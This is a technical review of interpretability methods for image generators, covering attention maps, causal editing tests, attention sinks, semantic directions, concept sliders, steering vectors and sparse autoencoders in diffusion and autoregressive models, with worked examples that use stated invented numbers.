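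Nobody can draw an outline for a word like "running", so fifty raters judged the attention maps by eye. They rated maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a map for "quickly" could pass as one for "running", and claim only that the maps are plausible.

Summing attention maps across all heads and denoising steps also discards information. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) identifies the heads that respond most to a concept instead of treating all heads alike. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the denoising steps separate, so users can watch two words compete for the same region.

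### Prompt-to-prompt editing as a test of cause

An attention map can match an object's outline even if the attention did not help produce the object. Once a dog has begun to take shape in the latent, positions inside it may match the word "dog" only because they already look like one. To find out whether the attention weights affect the image, researchers have to change them and see whether the image changes.

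Hertz, Mokady and colleagues used attention maps to link words to image regions shortly before DAAM appeared, in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022). They worked at Google and used Imagen, a diffusion model whose weights Google kept private. Attention analysis has therefore already succeeded on a closed generator, though only for people inside the company.

Their method generates two pictures in parallel from the same random seed, one for the original prompt and one for an edited prompt. At each step, it overwrites the second picture's attention weights M with those of the first but keeps the edited prompt's value vectors V:

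output = M(original prompt) · V(edited prompt)

The weights determine where in the image each word acts, and the values determine what it adds there. When the researchers changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" and overwrote the new weights with the original ones, the new cake kept the old one's shape and position. Without the overwriting, the same seed gave an entirely different composition. They could also put more or less snow on a "snowy mountain" by multiplying the weights for "snowy" by a chosen factor.

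Overwriting the attention weights at every step constrained the image so much that changing "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt still produced a bicycle. When the researchers stopped overwriting partway through, the image showed a car and kept its composition, which suggests that the early steps fix the layout.

Hertz and colleagues support these claims with example pictures, not success rates, but the examples would be hard to explain if the weights had no effect on layout. The experiment doesn't fully validate DAAM, however, because it kept the weights of each head and step separate and so doesn't show that their sum measures a word's influence.

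A word can also affect the image in ways its own attention map doesn't show. Tang and colleagues held all the attention maps for "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" fixed and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. They attribute this to the map for "rusty", which spread far beyond the shovel. But the text encoder processes the prompt from left to right, so the vector for "shed" may contain information from "wooden". In that case, part of the adjective's effect would appear on the map for "shed". Self-attention between image positions can also carry a word's effect from the shovel to the wall behind it.

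### Why the largest weight need not mean the largest contribution

Attention weights are only half of the calculation, because an image position receives each token's value vector multiplied by its weight. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one position in a picture of a red cup attends to three text tokens.

| Text token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
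| Marker that opens the prompt | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "red" | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| "cup" | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 |

The opening marker gets 70% of the attention but contributes the least. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, the head can place its weight on a token with a short value vector, which adds little to the output.

Ignoring the length of value vectors has a limited effect on DAAM's maps. In a given cross-attention head, the value vector for "cup" is the same at every image position, so multiplying by its length makes the whole map brighter or darker without changing its shape. That may be why attention weights alone outline objects fairly well. Ignoring length causes errors when a researcher compares two words or adds up heads whose value vectors differ in length.

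Attention sinks are tokens that attract far more attention than their meaning warrants. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Infinity and in two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1 and Z-Image. In FLUX.1, the sinks included the eighth text position, the boundary between text and image, and the bottom left corner of the picture. Removing these three lowered the model's GenEval score only from 67.1 to about 65. In Infinity, the main sink was the single token of the coarsest map. Removing it from the start cut the score from 64.6 to 11.4, but removing it only from the fourth scale onwards left the score at 62.9.

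The sink in Infinity represents the whole image at the coarsest scale, so removing it also removes content that later scales build on. A token with a high attention weight may therefore be either dispensable or essential, and only an intervention can show which. Sinks also make it risky to apply DAAM to FLUX.1 unchanged, since a word in the eighth position could look important because of its position.

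### Diffusion transformers with joint attention

Joint attention updates the text vectors along with the image, so mapping a word that isn't in the prompt would require adding it, which would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem for Flux, the model family that includes FLUX.1.

One method gives the network extra tokens for concepts such as "dragon" or "sky". These tokens pass through the same layers as the prompt and use the same learned projections. They can read from the image and from each other, but neither the image nor the prompt can read from them, so adding them doesn't change the picture.

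The other change concerns which numbers go into the map. Helbling and colleagues ignore the attention weights and compare the attention layer's output vectors, o, for image patch x and concept c:

map(x, c) = softmax over concepts of (oₓ · o_c)

They average this over the last 10 of the 18 layers that process text and image in separate streams. The softmax divides each patch's weight among the concepts, so including a few background concepts such as "grass" helps.

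To test the maps, the researchers added noise to real photographs, passed them through the network and compared the maps with outlines drawn by people. The table gives the average intersection over union (IoU) in percent.

| Map | Network | ImageNet photographs, one main object | Pascal VOC photographs, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| Raw attention weights | Flux | 59.9 | 27.0 |
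| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 51.4 |

The comparison with DAAM changes both the method and the network, so the two Flux rows are more informative. Raw attention weights locate single objects almost as well in Flux as DAAM does in SDXL, so joint attention doesn't destroy the link between words and regions. Using the output vectors improves the maps, especially when a photograph contains several kinds of object. Value vectors alone scored only about 30% on the ImageNet photographs, so the improvement comes from the information the layer gathers through attention.

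These maps measure something different from DAAM's, however. The concept tokens cannot influence the picture, so a map for "dragon" shows where the network represents something like a dragon, not what the word "dragon" in a prompt did. Testing for influence would require altering the prompt's own tokens, as Hertz and colleagues did in Imagen. A shared softmax needn't prevent such a test, since some of Imagen's layers also apply one softmax to text and image together, and the researchers overwrote only the attention weights on text. But the edit would also change the text vectors in Flux, whereas Imagen's stay fixed during generation.

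### Layer, scale and position in next-scale generators

For Infinity, which has cross-attention like Stable Diffusion, Jiang and colleagues combine weights and value vectors in a method called LoCo. For layer ℓ, scale s and image position p, they compute

score(ℓ, s, p) = ‖[Σⱼ a₁ⱼv₁ⱼ ; … ; Σⱼ a_Hⱼv_Hⱼ]‖

Here a is an attention weight, v is a value vector, j runs over the concept's tokens, and the semicolons mean that the results from all H heads are joined into one vector before its length is taken. In the red cup example, with one head, the contributions of "red" and "cup" are vectors of length 0.20 and 0.60. The score for "red cup" is √(0.20² + 0.60²) ≈ 0.63 if these vectors are perpendicular and 0.40 if they point in opposite directions.

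To average the score over many scenes, the researchers built LoCoBench, a collection of about 66,000 prompts for 1,467 concepts in ten categories, including animals, artists, brands and weapons. The resulting localisation map has one value for each combination of layer, scale and position.

As controls for their swap of neutral text at the highest-scoring 5% of positions, Jiang and colleagues made the same swap at the lowest-scoring 5% and at a random 5%. They used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched the concept and the rest of the prompt. These are the results for Infinity, averaged over 500 prompts:

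| Positions changed | Match with the concept | Match with the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The controls make this stronger evidence than a heat map that merely looks right. If changing any 5% of the positions could suppress the concept, the random choice would have worked about as well. Using the scores lowered the match with the concept by 0.099 in one pass, and a slower search that tried every block of layer and scale in turn lowered it only slightly more, by 0.102. The swap raised FID on ordinary captions, so it is not harmless even though the background score did not change.

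The highest-scoring positions were also stable. For four concepts, the top 5% of positions had an average overlap (IoU) of about 90% across random seeds and 84% across prompts. The average overlap between different concepts was only 4.4%, little more than the roughly 2.6% expected for two random sets of that size.

The positions on LoCo's localisation map mostly stay the same when the seed or the prompt changes, even though objects in the generated picture move. The map therefore shows where in the network's computation a concept usually enters, and not, as DAAM's does, which part of a particular picture the word produced. Most of the signal also lies at the two coarsest scales, the first of which has a single token for the whole picture and so cannot separate left from right. A researcher who wanted the equivalent of a DAAM map could use the scores for a single prompt at the finer scales,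 but would have to test whether those scores follow the objects.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that layer-wise methods from diffusion localise concepts poorly in next-scale models. They base this on a fine-tuning test in which choosing what to update by layer alone left 96 detections of nudity, compared with 159 by scale alone, 87 by layer and scale together, and 82 when the whole model was updated. Scale therefore matters, but only in combination with layer. The experiment collapsed LoCo's own scores to layers, so it doesn't directly test the localisation methods that other researchers developed for diffusion models.

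### Raster-order generators

LlamaGen's image tokens can attend to every word of the prompt, so it is easy to extract a map for each word. *Anchor Token Matching* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) visualised these attention weights in the version of LlamaGen that takes text prompts and found hardly any trace of the layout. The attention between image tokens was more informative, with tokens from the same object showing similar patterns. The paper did not score the maps against outlines, so it is unclear how much worse the word maps are than DAAM's.

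Hu and colleagues also tried prompt-to-prompt editing, in which they injected the original picture's attention maps while generating the edited one. This preserved the layout but distorted the content, with blurred textures and inconsistent lighting. They attribute this to a mismatch between the old maps and the new sequence of tokens. Unlike Imagen, LlamaGen also cannot repair a flawed edit in later steps. Their final method leaves the attention maps alone. Instead, it samples several candidate tokens at each position in the edited picture and picks the one closest to the original picture's token.

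They also argue that early tokens set the global structure and late tokens set only the detail. Disturbing the first 20% of the tokens lowered structural similarity (SSIM, an average over local comparisons of two pictures) by 0.56, while disturbing the last 20% lowered it by 0.08. Much of this gap follows from the order of generation, because a change to the last fifth of the tokens affects little besides the bottom fifth of the picture. If the rest stays the same, a drop of 0.08 overall means a drop of 0.40 within that fifth, which is too large to come from fine detail alone.

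Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a small LlamaGen model in *Understand Before You Generate*. The model has 111 million parameters and generates images from 1,000 ImageNet classes. In every layer they visualised, it attended mainly to neighbouring image tokens and to the first token, which holds the condition. Because that condition is a single class label, the result doesn't show how the model would divide its attention among the words of a prompt.

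Attention between neighbouring image tokens could make an attribution map misleading even if the model follows the prompt perfectly. Suppose the tokens along the rim of a cup attend to the word "red" in the prompt, and those below copy the colour from the tokens above them. A map for "red" would mark only the rim, although the word determined the colour of the whole cup. A researcher would have to trace the influence from token to token to recover the rest.

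Yue and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. They used the probes to predict the object's class from the sixth layer at eight points during generation, with the class label withheld. Accuracy rose as more of the picture became available, then fell after about step 192 of 256, when three quarters of the rows were complete. The researchers interpret this drop as a failure to retain the meaning of the picture. But the model may need less of that information for the last rows, since they often show ground or background, and it can still retrieve what earlier tokens encoded. The probes also detect only information that a simple classifier can extract from one layer and position.

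Yue and colleagues then retrained the model, hiding a quarter of the tokens from attention and adding objectives that made its features agree across steps and across altered views of an image. Probe accuracy rose from 21% to 55%, the late decline disappeared, and attention spread to related parts of the object. The architecture and raster order stayed the same, so the narrow attention came at least partly from training. A company with a closed model could therefore get far more informative maps from a similar transformer if it trained it differently.

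### What a map of a diffusion decoder would miss

If GPT-4o is a two-stage hybrid, its diffusion decoder is the part most like Stable Diffusion, and the decoder's attention maps would be the easiest to interpret with existing tools. But those maps could miss how the model links words to image regions. Given the prompt "a red cup to the left of a blue plate", the backbone may produce image tokens that place a red cup on the left before the decoder starts.

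A decoder that receives only these tokens does not receive the word "red", so its attention would link image patches to image tokens, probably those for the same location. The map would look just as tidy if the backbone had swapped the colours, because the decoder would be correctly rendering a blue cup from the tokens it received.

Some decoders might also receive the prompt. A decoder's map for "red" could then highlight the cup because the backbone had already made it red, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the decoder had bound the colour to the object. A researcher could test for this in an open hybrid of this kind by changing "red" to "green" for the backbone only, and then for the decoder only. If the cup turns green only when the backbone's prompt changes, the backbone sets the colour and the decoder's map reflects it.

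Researchers who can record both stages could also combine their maps. If D(x, t) is the weight that patch x of the picture gives to image token t, and B(t, k) is the weight that token t gave to word k, then

combined(x, k) = Σₜ D(x, t) · B(t, k)

This formula has the same weakness as the raster maps, because B is close to zero for any token that copied its colour from a neighbour.

Even the backbone's map may highlight the wrong word. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) gave Liquid and Janus-Pro questions that describe an object, and counted only those the model answered correctly without naming the object. Pictures made from the model's internal state at the last word of the description showed the object in 11 of 13 cases for Liquid and 4 of 6 for Janus-Pro. The samples are small, and the experiment tested what the object was, not where it would go. Still, the results suggest that a backbone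 can combine a whole description into its internal state at the last word before it generates any of the image. If image tokens then attended to that word, the other words would look irrelevant in the map.

### Method transfer and finding transfer

Whether an attention-map method transfers to another model depends more on how text enters the network than on whether the network uses diffusion. The strongest evidence outside diffusion comes from Infinity, which has cross-attention, although the method had to include value vectors and a third dimension for scale. In Flux, the method needed concept tokens and output vectors. The Flux maps have passed tests of whether they locate the region a word refers to, but not tests of whether the mapped attention causes what appears there. LlamaGen's attention weights are easy to collect, but the resulting maps contain little information about layout, and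 injecting them damages the image.

LlamaGen is probably the better guide to GPT-4o's backbone, because a transformer "natively embedded" in a chat model is likely to keep text and image tokens in one sequence. DAAM would run on such a backbone if OpenAI allowed it, but an intervention would have to confirm the maps before anyone could trust them.

 

Findings transfer even less well. "The layout forms early" means different things in different models. In Imagen it refers to the early steps of denoising the whole picture, in Infinity to the coarsest maps, and in LlamaGen to little more than the fact that the top rows come first. Attention sinks appear in different places even in FLUX.1 and Z-Image, which are both diffusion transformers.

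Some findings about Stable Diffusion involve effects that outsiders can check for in a generator's images. Tang and colleagues found that prompts for two similar things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", produced both objects 52% of the time, compared with 61% for dissimilar pairs. The attention maps of similar pairs also overlapped about twice as much, and images with heavily overlapping maps were usually wrong. Anyone can count how often a closed generator leaves out one of the two objects, but only its developer can currently find out whether overlapping attention is the reason.

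## Semantic directions and sparse autoencoder features

An attribution map shows where a prompt word acts in a picture, but not what the network has encoded there. To study the encoding, researchers record the vectors inside a network and look for parts that correspond to an attribute such as age or colour. They can look for one semantic direction per attribute, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Both methods matured on Stable Diffusion and its relatives. Researchers have since tried both on autoregressive (AR) generators, but so far have tested directions much more thoroughly than features.

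### Directions in the bottleneck

Kwon and colleagues (2023) reported that the activations at the bottleneck of a diffusion model's U-Net, where the image grid is coarsest, form a space with meaningful directions. They called this space h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the simplest kind of direction, a difference vector. Subtracting the activations for an unsmiling face from those for a smiling one gives a vector that makes another face smile when added during generation. The bottleneck produces new activations at every denoising step, so a complete direction contains one offset per step. Each offset is a small map with separate values for each position on the coarse grid.

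*FLUID* (2025), which uses h-space to disguise faces in photographs, gives the formula for adding an offset Δh. Without the fresh noise that some samplers add, one denoising step is

zₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · P(ε̂ with h + Δh) + D(ε̂ with h)

Here P is the current estimate of the clean image, (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ, and D is the noise that remains after this step, √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂. Only the first term uses the altered noise estimate, because altering both would nearly cancel the edit. If ᾱ rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in one step, ε̂ has a factor of −0.72 in the first term and +0.69 in the second. Altering both leaves a net factor of −0.03, about 1/25 of the effect of altering only the first. Haas and colleagues found that altering both terms still works, but produces weaker edits.

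The same direction in h-space works on many images. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) describes the space as homogeneous (a direction has much the same effect on different images), linear (a longer vector has a proportionally larger effect), robust, and consistent across time steps. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) similarly reports that, in latent diffusion models, the styles of different artists form separate clusters in h-space at every time step. The timing of an edit still matters. The method in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) adds its offsets only during the steps when the model forms high-level content.

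### Concept Sliders

A semantic direction can also lie in a model's weights. Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + μ · BA

If W is a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix and the rank is 4, B and A together hold 10,240 numbers, compared with 1.6 million in W. The factor μ is the slider. Raising it strengthens the attribute, and a negative value reverses the attribute.

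Gandikota and colleagues train a slider from prompts or from pictures. For prompts, as *FreeSliders* (2025) explains, the adapted model's noise prediction has to match a combination of the original model's predictions for a neutral, a positive and a negative prompt, such as "person", "old person" and "young person". For concepts that are hard to put into words, Gandikota and colleagues use pairs of pictures, A and B, and minimise

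‖ε̂₋(noisy A) − ε‖² + ‖ε̂₊(noisy B) − ε‖²

where the subscripts mean that the adapter runs with negative or positive strength. The same matrices B and A have to push the model towards the first picture in one direction and towards the second in the other, so they learn what distinguishes the two.

Sliders don't seem to need a particular kind of layer. *CASL* (2026) re-implements them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for comparison, using an adapter that changes linear and convolutional layers but not cross-attention, while the version in *FreeSliders* changes only attention layers. They don't need a U-Net either. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains an adapter on a diffusion transformer and runs it with positive or negative strength to switch the lights in a scene on or off.

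These edits benefit from repeated denoising because they can start partway through generation. *CASL* leaves the adapter off until time step 500, about halfway through, to preserve the rest of the image. By then the layout has largely formed, so an age slider can change a face without making it look like a different person.

### Substitutes in a model without a bottleneck

A raster-order AR generator has neither a bottleneck nor repeated passes over the whole picture, so most parts of these techniques need a substitute.

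| In Stable Diffusion | In a raster-order AR generator |
|---|---|
| Coarsest layer of the U-Net | A layer chosen by experiment |
| One offset map per denoising step | One vector per image token |
| Separate terms for clean image and noise | No equivalent; the vector goes straight into the hidden state |
| Slider loss on noise predictions | The same loss on next-token logits |
| Edit starts once the layout has formed | Edit starts at a later token, so the rows above stay as they are |

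Concept Sliders should be the easier technique to rebuild, because an adapter can modify any weight matrix and the loss only compares predictions. Those predictions would have to be conditioned on the same preceding image tokens, as in the guidance-based concept removal of *OBLIVIATE*. The delayed start is harder to replace, because switching on an age slider halfway through a portrait could leave a young forehead above an old chin.

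### Steering vectors in three autoregressive generators

Theory does not determine whether an AR generator that represents age has a single direction for it. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) found such directions in Emu3.5, Liquid and the 8-billion-parameter UniAR. Each model predicts discrete text and image tokens with one set of weights.

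For each concept the researchers built 100 pairs that differed only in the attribute. Some were sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and others were two edited versions of one picture. The steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states h of the two members:

v = (1/100) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

h is the state at the last word of a sentence, or the average state over all image tokens of a picture. The researchers scaled v to unit length and added α · v to every token the model generated, in four neighbouring layers, or eight in Emu3.5. A language model then judged whether the steered output showed more of the attribute than the unsteered one, over 20 prompts and a range of steering strengths. A score of 1 means the language model always identified the attribute correctly.

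Vectors from pictures scored 0.83 on images in UniAR's middle layers, but 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. The judge could answer "tie", which counted as a failure. A useless vector would therefore score 0 if the judge always answered "tie" and 0.5 if it always guessed, so the two lower scores are hard to interpret.

More surprisingly, vectors built from sentences also steered images. At UniAR's middle layers, they had 84% of the effect of vectors built from pictures. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, they had on average 110% and 120% of the effect, mainly because the picture vectors in those models were weak, according to Zeng and colleagues. Even a sentence vector for formal versus colloquial English changed the clothes and interiors in UniAR's pictures. Zeng and colleagues report that an earlier study of BAGEL by Wang and Li found transfer from text to images but little in the other direction. BAGEL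 has largely separate weights for the two tasks and denoises its images, so either difference could explain this result.

These results would be useful to OpenAI if GPT-4o's image generator shares its weights with the chat model. OpenAI could then look for image directions using text, where matched pairs are easy to write.

Steering mostly failed for left versus right. Across the three models, sentence vectors had 8% of the effect on images that picture vectors had, and picture vectors moved objects with moderate success only in UniAR. The method makes this likely, because averaging over all image tokens discards most of the information about where an object is, and adding the same vector at every position favors none of them. An h-space offset avoids this limitation because it has separate values for each position. A fairer AR equivalent would use a different vector for each token.

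### The tokens that receive the vector

A vector's effect also depends on where in the token sequence the researcher adds it. *LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) studied Janus-Pro, which generates 576 image tokens in raster order on a 24 by 24 grid. A linear probe read an object's colour from the model's internal states with 67.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But when the prompt asked for another colour, adding a colour direction to only the first tokens changed the object's colour in just 26.7% of trials, about as often as adding a random vector. Adding the same direction to all the tokens succeeded in nearly every trial, so a test of only the first tokens would have missed the direction's causal role.

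To find out which tokens matter for each attribute, Huang generated images from pairs of prompts, such as "a red car" and "a blue car", and copied the internal states of one run into the other over increasingly long stretches of tokens. The number of objects switched to the other image's value in half the pairs after 48 tokens, and their position after 84. Size, colour and material needed between 163 and 232 tokens. The figures for number and position come from only eight and three pairs of prompts, respectively. In LlamaGen, where Huang had at least 34 pairs per attribute, position again changed before colour and material.

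Huang compares this order with SAE studies of diffusion models, in which composition becomes fixed early in denoising while style and texture remain editable. The similarity suggests that the finding might transfer, but raster order offers a simpler explanation. Huang also copied the states for four rows at a time. Copying the fifth to eighth rows changed the object's colour in 37% of cases, copying any of the last eight rows never did, and the most important rows tended to be lower when the object was lower. Huang takes this as evidence against an artefact of raster order, because an artefact would put the effect in the last rows. But the same results would appear if the model sets an object's colour while drawing it. Colour would then come late in Janus-Pro because most objects don't begin at the top edge. In a diffusion model, an object's vertical position should not affect when its colour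 forms.

Huang's tests on a third model, Lumina-mGPT 2.0, support the explanation for the left-right failure. Adding one vector to the whole sequence could change an object's colour, but adding a vector meant to swap left and right or to add an object ruined the image. Copying the states from another run, which differ from token to token, did move objects.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To extract a direction, a researcher has to decide beforehand which attribute to look for. A sparse autoencoder requires no such list. It takes a recorded vector h and computes a score for each entry in its dictionary. In the common top-k version, it keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero:

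s = TopK(W_enc · (h − b) + c)

The matrix W_enc and the offsets b and c are learned. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that remain active:

ĥ = b + Σ sᵢ · fᵢ

where fᵢ is the learned vector for feature i. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². If the scores for four features are 3.0, 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, and k is 2, then ĥ = b + 3.0 · f₁ + 1.5 · f₃. Because the autoencoder has to describe every vector with so few features, it tends to learn patterns that recur across many pictures, and people can often name them. Each fᵢ is also a direction that researchers can add to the network or subtract from it.

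### Switching features on and off in SDXL Turbo

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that needs one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt through cross-attention. The researchers chose the four blocks that most affected the image and recorded what each one added to the image features. They used 1.5 million prompts and recorded one vector for each position in a 16 by 16 grid, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features, with 160 active at a time.

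By adding features to chosen regions and examining the pictures, they arrived at a tentative role for each block.

| Block | Place in the U-Net | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Downward path | Overall composition |
| mid.0 | Bottleneck | Abstract content, not well understood |
| up.0.0 | Upward path | Objects and local detail |
| up.0.1 | Upward path | Colour, texture and style |

To switch a feature on or off, they changed the block's output ΔD at each position to ΔD + A · f, where f is the feature's vector and A is its strength at that position, which may be negative. SDXL itself needs an adjustment because it uses classifier-free guidance. Adding the feature to both the prompted and the unprompted predictions makes its effects cancel, so they added it to the prompted prediction and subtracted it from the unprompted one.

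They then built a benchmark, RIEBench, to measure these effects. It generates two pictures from the same noise and from prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny. A segmentation model outlines each animal. The researchers subtract features active inside one outline and add features from the other, then measure how well the result matches the other prompt and how far it departs from the original picture. In eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features gave a better match for a given amount of change than single neurons or raw activations did. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes reappeared elsewhere in the picture. Copying the raw activations was also highly effective, so much of the success came from choosing the right place in the network, while the SAE added finer control.

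Results on RIEBench support the roles of the two upward blocks. Most of the features selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, while up.0.0 contributed the most for the other edits. Few came from down.2.1, although features from that block had strong effects when the researchers added them by hand. This may be because both pictures in the benchmark start from the same noise and usually have similar layouts, so composition features seldom differ between them.

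The bottleneck features had little effect, which seems to conflict with the h-space results, but the two methods alter different quantities. An h-space edit changes all the activations at the bottleneck, usually in only one term of the denoising step, while Surkov and colleagues changed only what one transformer block added. Even so, the bottleneck was the least useful of these four blocks to edit, so the h-space results don't establish that it is the best place to edit every U-Net.

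The dictionaries learned from SDXL Turbo's one-step setting also worked in its four-step setting and, without retraining, in the original SDXL over 20 steps. The findings therefore transferred, but between closely related models, since SDXL Turbo is a distilled version of SDXL. For FLUX.1, Surkov and colleagues had to train a new autoencoder, so only the method transferred.

### Features in a large diffusion transformer

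Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) studied FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model, in more detail in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. They used Schnell, the version that can generate an image in one step, and focused on layer 18 of the blocks that process text and image in separate streams. Layer 18 is about halfway through the model by parameter count.

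Standard training left more than 99% of the features dead, meaning they never became active. Most of the variation in FLUX.1's activations lies in a few dozen directions, and an autoencoder can reduce its error considerably by describing only those. The researchers rescaled the activations so that every direction varied equally, which reduced the share of dead features to below 30%. Without this step, someone applying the SDXL recipe might have concluded that FLUX.1 has few interpretable features.

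Shabalin and colleagues tested interpretability using a dictionary of 64,000 features with k = 64. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal model, wrote an explanation of each feature based on the pictures that activated it most, then judged which other pictures fitted that explanation. SAE features generally scored higher than the network's own neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely high. The researchers warn that the test may give high scores to features that respond to simple properties such as colour, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a feature represents an object or an idea.

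They also built a dictionary by a second method, which uses recorded activations as entries instead of learning them. This dictionary scored about as well as the SAE, but its entries more often stood for colours, textures and regions, while the SAE features more often stood for concrete things such as hats and faces. A dictionary's contents therefore depend partly on how researchers build it, even for a single layer of a single model.

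Steering FLUX.1 by adding a feature to part of the picture often produced what the feature's explanation predicted, but only if the prompt was already related. For example, a feature for anime style changed the result for "A cartoon" but had no effect on "A person". Shabalin and colleagues added features only during the first five of seven steps, because adding them throughout left visible artefacts. Subtracting a feature removed only small details. The researchers suggest that features in later layers have little effect unless they fit the image already forming in earlier layers.

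### Sparse autoencoders on the autoregressive side

Few sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been trained on the states AR models use to generate images. Huang trained one on the states of Janus-Pro's image tokens and found 148 features that each responded to one colour, covering all ten colours in the test. The SAE had only 256 entries, so its coverage is far narrower than that of the SAEs for SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1. Huang steered with a colour direction from the linear probe, so these experiments don't show what switching the SAE features would do.

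No published study appears to have matched the features of an AR or unified image generator with those of SDXL, so it is still an open question whether the two kinds of model share features. The closest evidence is indirect.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined CLIP and three similar models, which place images and captions in one shared space but don't generate images. They trained one autoencoder on the image vectors and another on the caption vectors, then paired features that were active on the same image-caption pairs. A baseball feature from the images and one from the captions had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity between their directions was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical directions. In all four models, even pairs with correlations above 0.8 generally pointed in noticeably different directions. Training the two autoencoders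 separately may account for some of the difference.

Lee and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a single autoencoder with enough entries will give such a concept one entry for images and another for text, because separate entries reconstruct both most accurately. The autoencoder can therefore make a shared concept look like two unrelated ones.

Zeng and colleagues found cosine similarities of up to 0.60 between text and image vectors in the generator UniAR. In Emu3.5, the similarities were close to zero for every concept except colour, yet sentence vectors still steered the model's images. Vectors evidently don't need to point in similar directions to have similar effects, so a low cosine similarity between two models' features wouldn't rule out a match. Cosine similarity is meaningless between unrelated models, because each network has its own coordinates.

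Image features may also be less well defined than text features. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that reads images. At layer 15, a standard SAE's features scored 0.869 for how consistently they responded to one concept in text, but only 0.492 in images. Some features mixed an object with its background, such as a park bench with the grass around it. Changing the training to favour coherent image regions raised the features' overlap with such regions from 0.516 to 0.594. A poor match between the features of two image generators could therefore reflect poorly defined features rather than a real difference between the models.

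### Matching the features of two models

The method Lee and colleagues used for images and captions also suits two generators if researchers can record activations in both. They first have to run both models on the same pictures. For a diffusion model, they would encode each picture as a latent, add a chosen amount of noise and run the network once. For an AR generator, they would convert the picture to tokens and run the model on the caption followed by those tokens, as in training. If the grids differ in size, as they do between SDXL Turbo (16 by 16) and Janus-Pro (24 by 24), the easiest option is to take each feature's highest activation anywhere in the picture. This also avoids a problem with raster order, where the model uses the state at one position to predict the token at the next.

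The researchers then correlate features across the two models, much as Dravid and colleagues did with neurons, and keep the pairs in which each feature is the other's best match. Repeating the search with one model's pictures shuffled shows how strong the best matches would be by chance, which matters more in larger dictionaries. With 1,000 pictures and normally distributed activations, the best of 64,000 unrelated candidates would typically have a correlation of about 0.14. Sparse features can have much higher correlations by chance. For example, two features that are each active on only one picture have a correlation of 1 if it is the same picture.

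A second baseline should come from matching two dictionaries trained on the same model. If only 60% of the features in one FLUX.1 dictionary have a counterpart in another FLUX.1 dictionary, then a 60% match between FLUX.1 and Janus-Pro dictionaries would be an excellent result.

Finally, the researchers have to switch on matched features in both models and compare the pictures. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why. Feature A in a diffusion model and feature B in an AR generator are each active on 500 of 10,000 pictures, mostly of snowy streets. Both are active on 400 of them, so, counting each feature simply as on or off, the correlation is

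r = (400 · 9,400 − 100 · 100) / (500 · 9,500) = 0.79

If the pictures were shuffled, the two features would share about 25 pictures and have a correlation near zero. Suppose the best match for A after shuffling has a correlation of only 0.05. A and B are then clearly a pair by correlation alone. The researchers generate 200 street scenes from prompts that don't mention snow and count how many contain snow.

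| Intervention | Snow in the diffusion model | Snow in the AR generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Random feature, same strength | 3% | 3% |
| Matched feature (A or B) | 75% | 4% |
| Steering vector for snow, same layer | 80% | 60% |

Switching on A adds snow, but switching on B does almost nothing. The last row shows that the AR generator's layer can influence snow. B might respond to snow in the tokens already present without affecting later ones. The neurons in the two-pixel example also correlated perfectly but had different effects.

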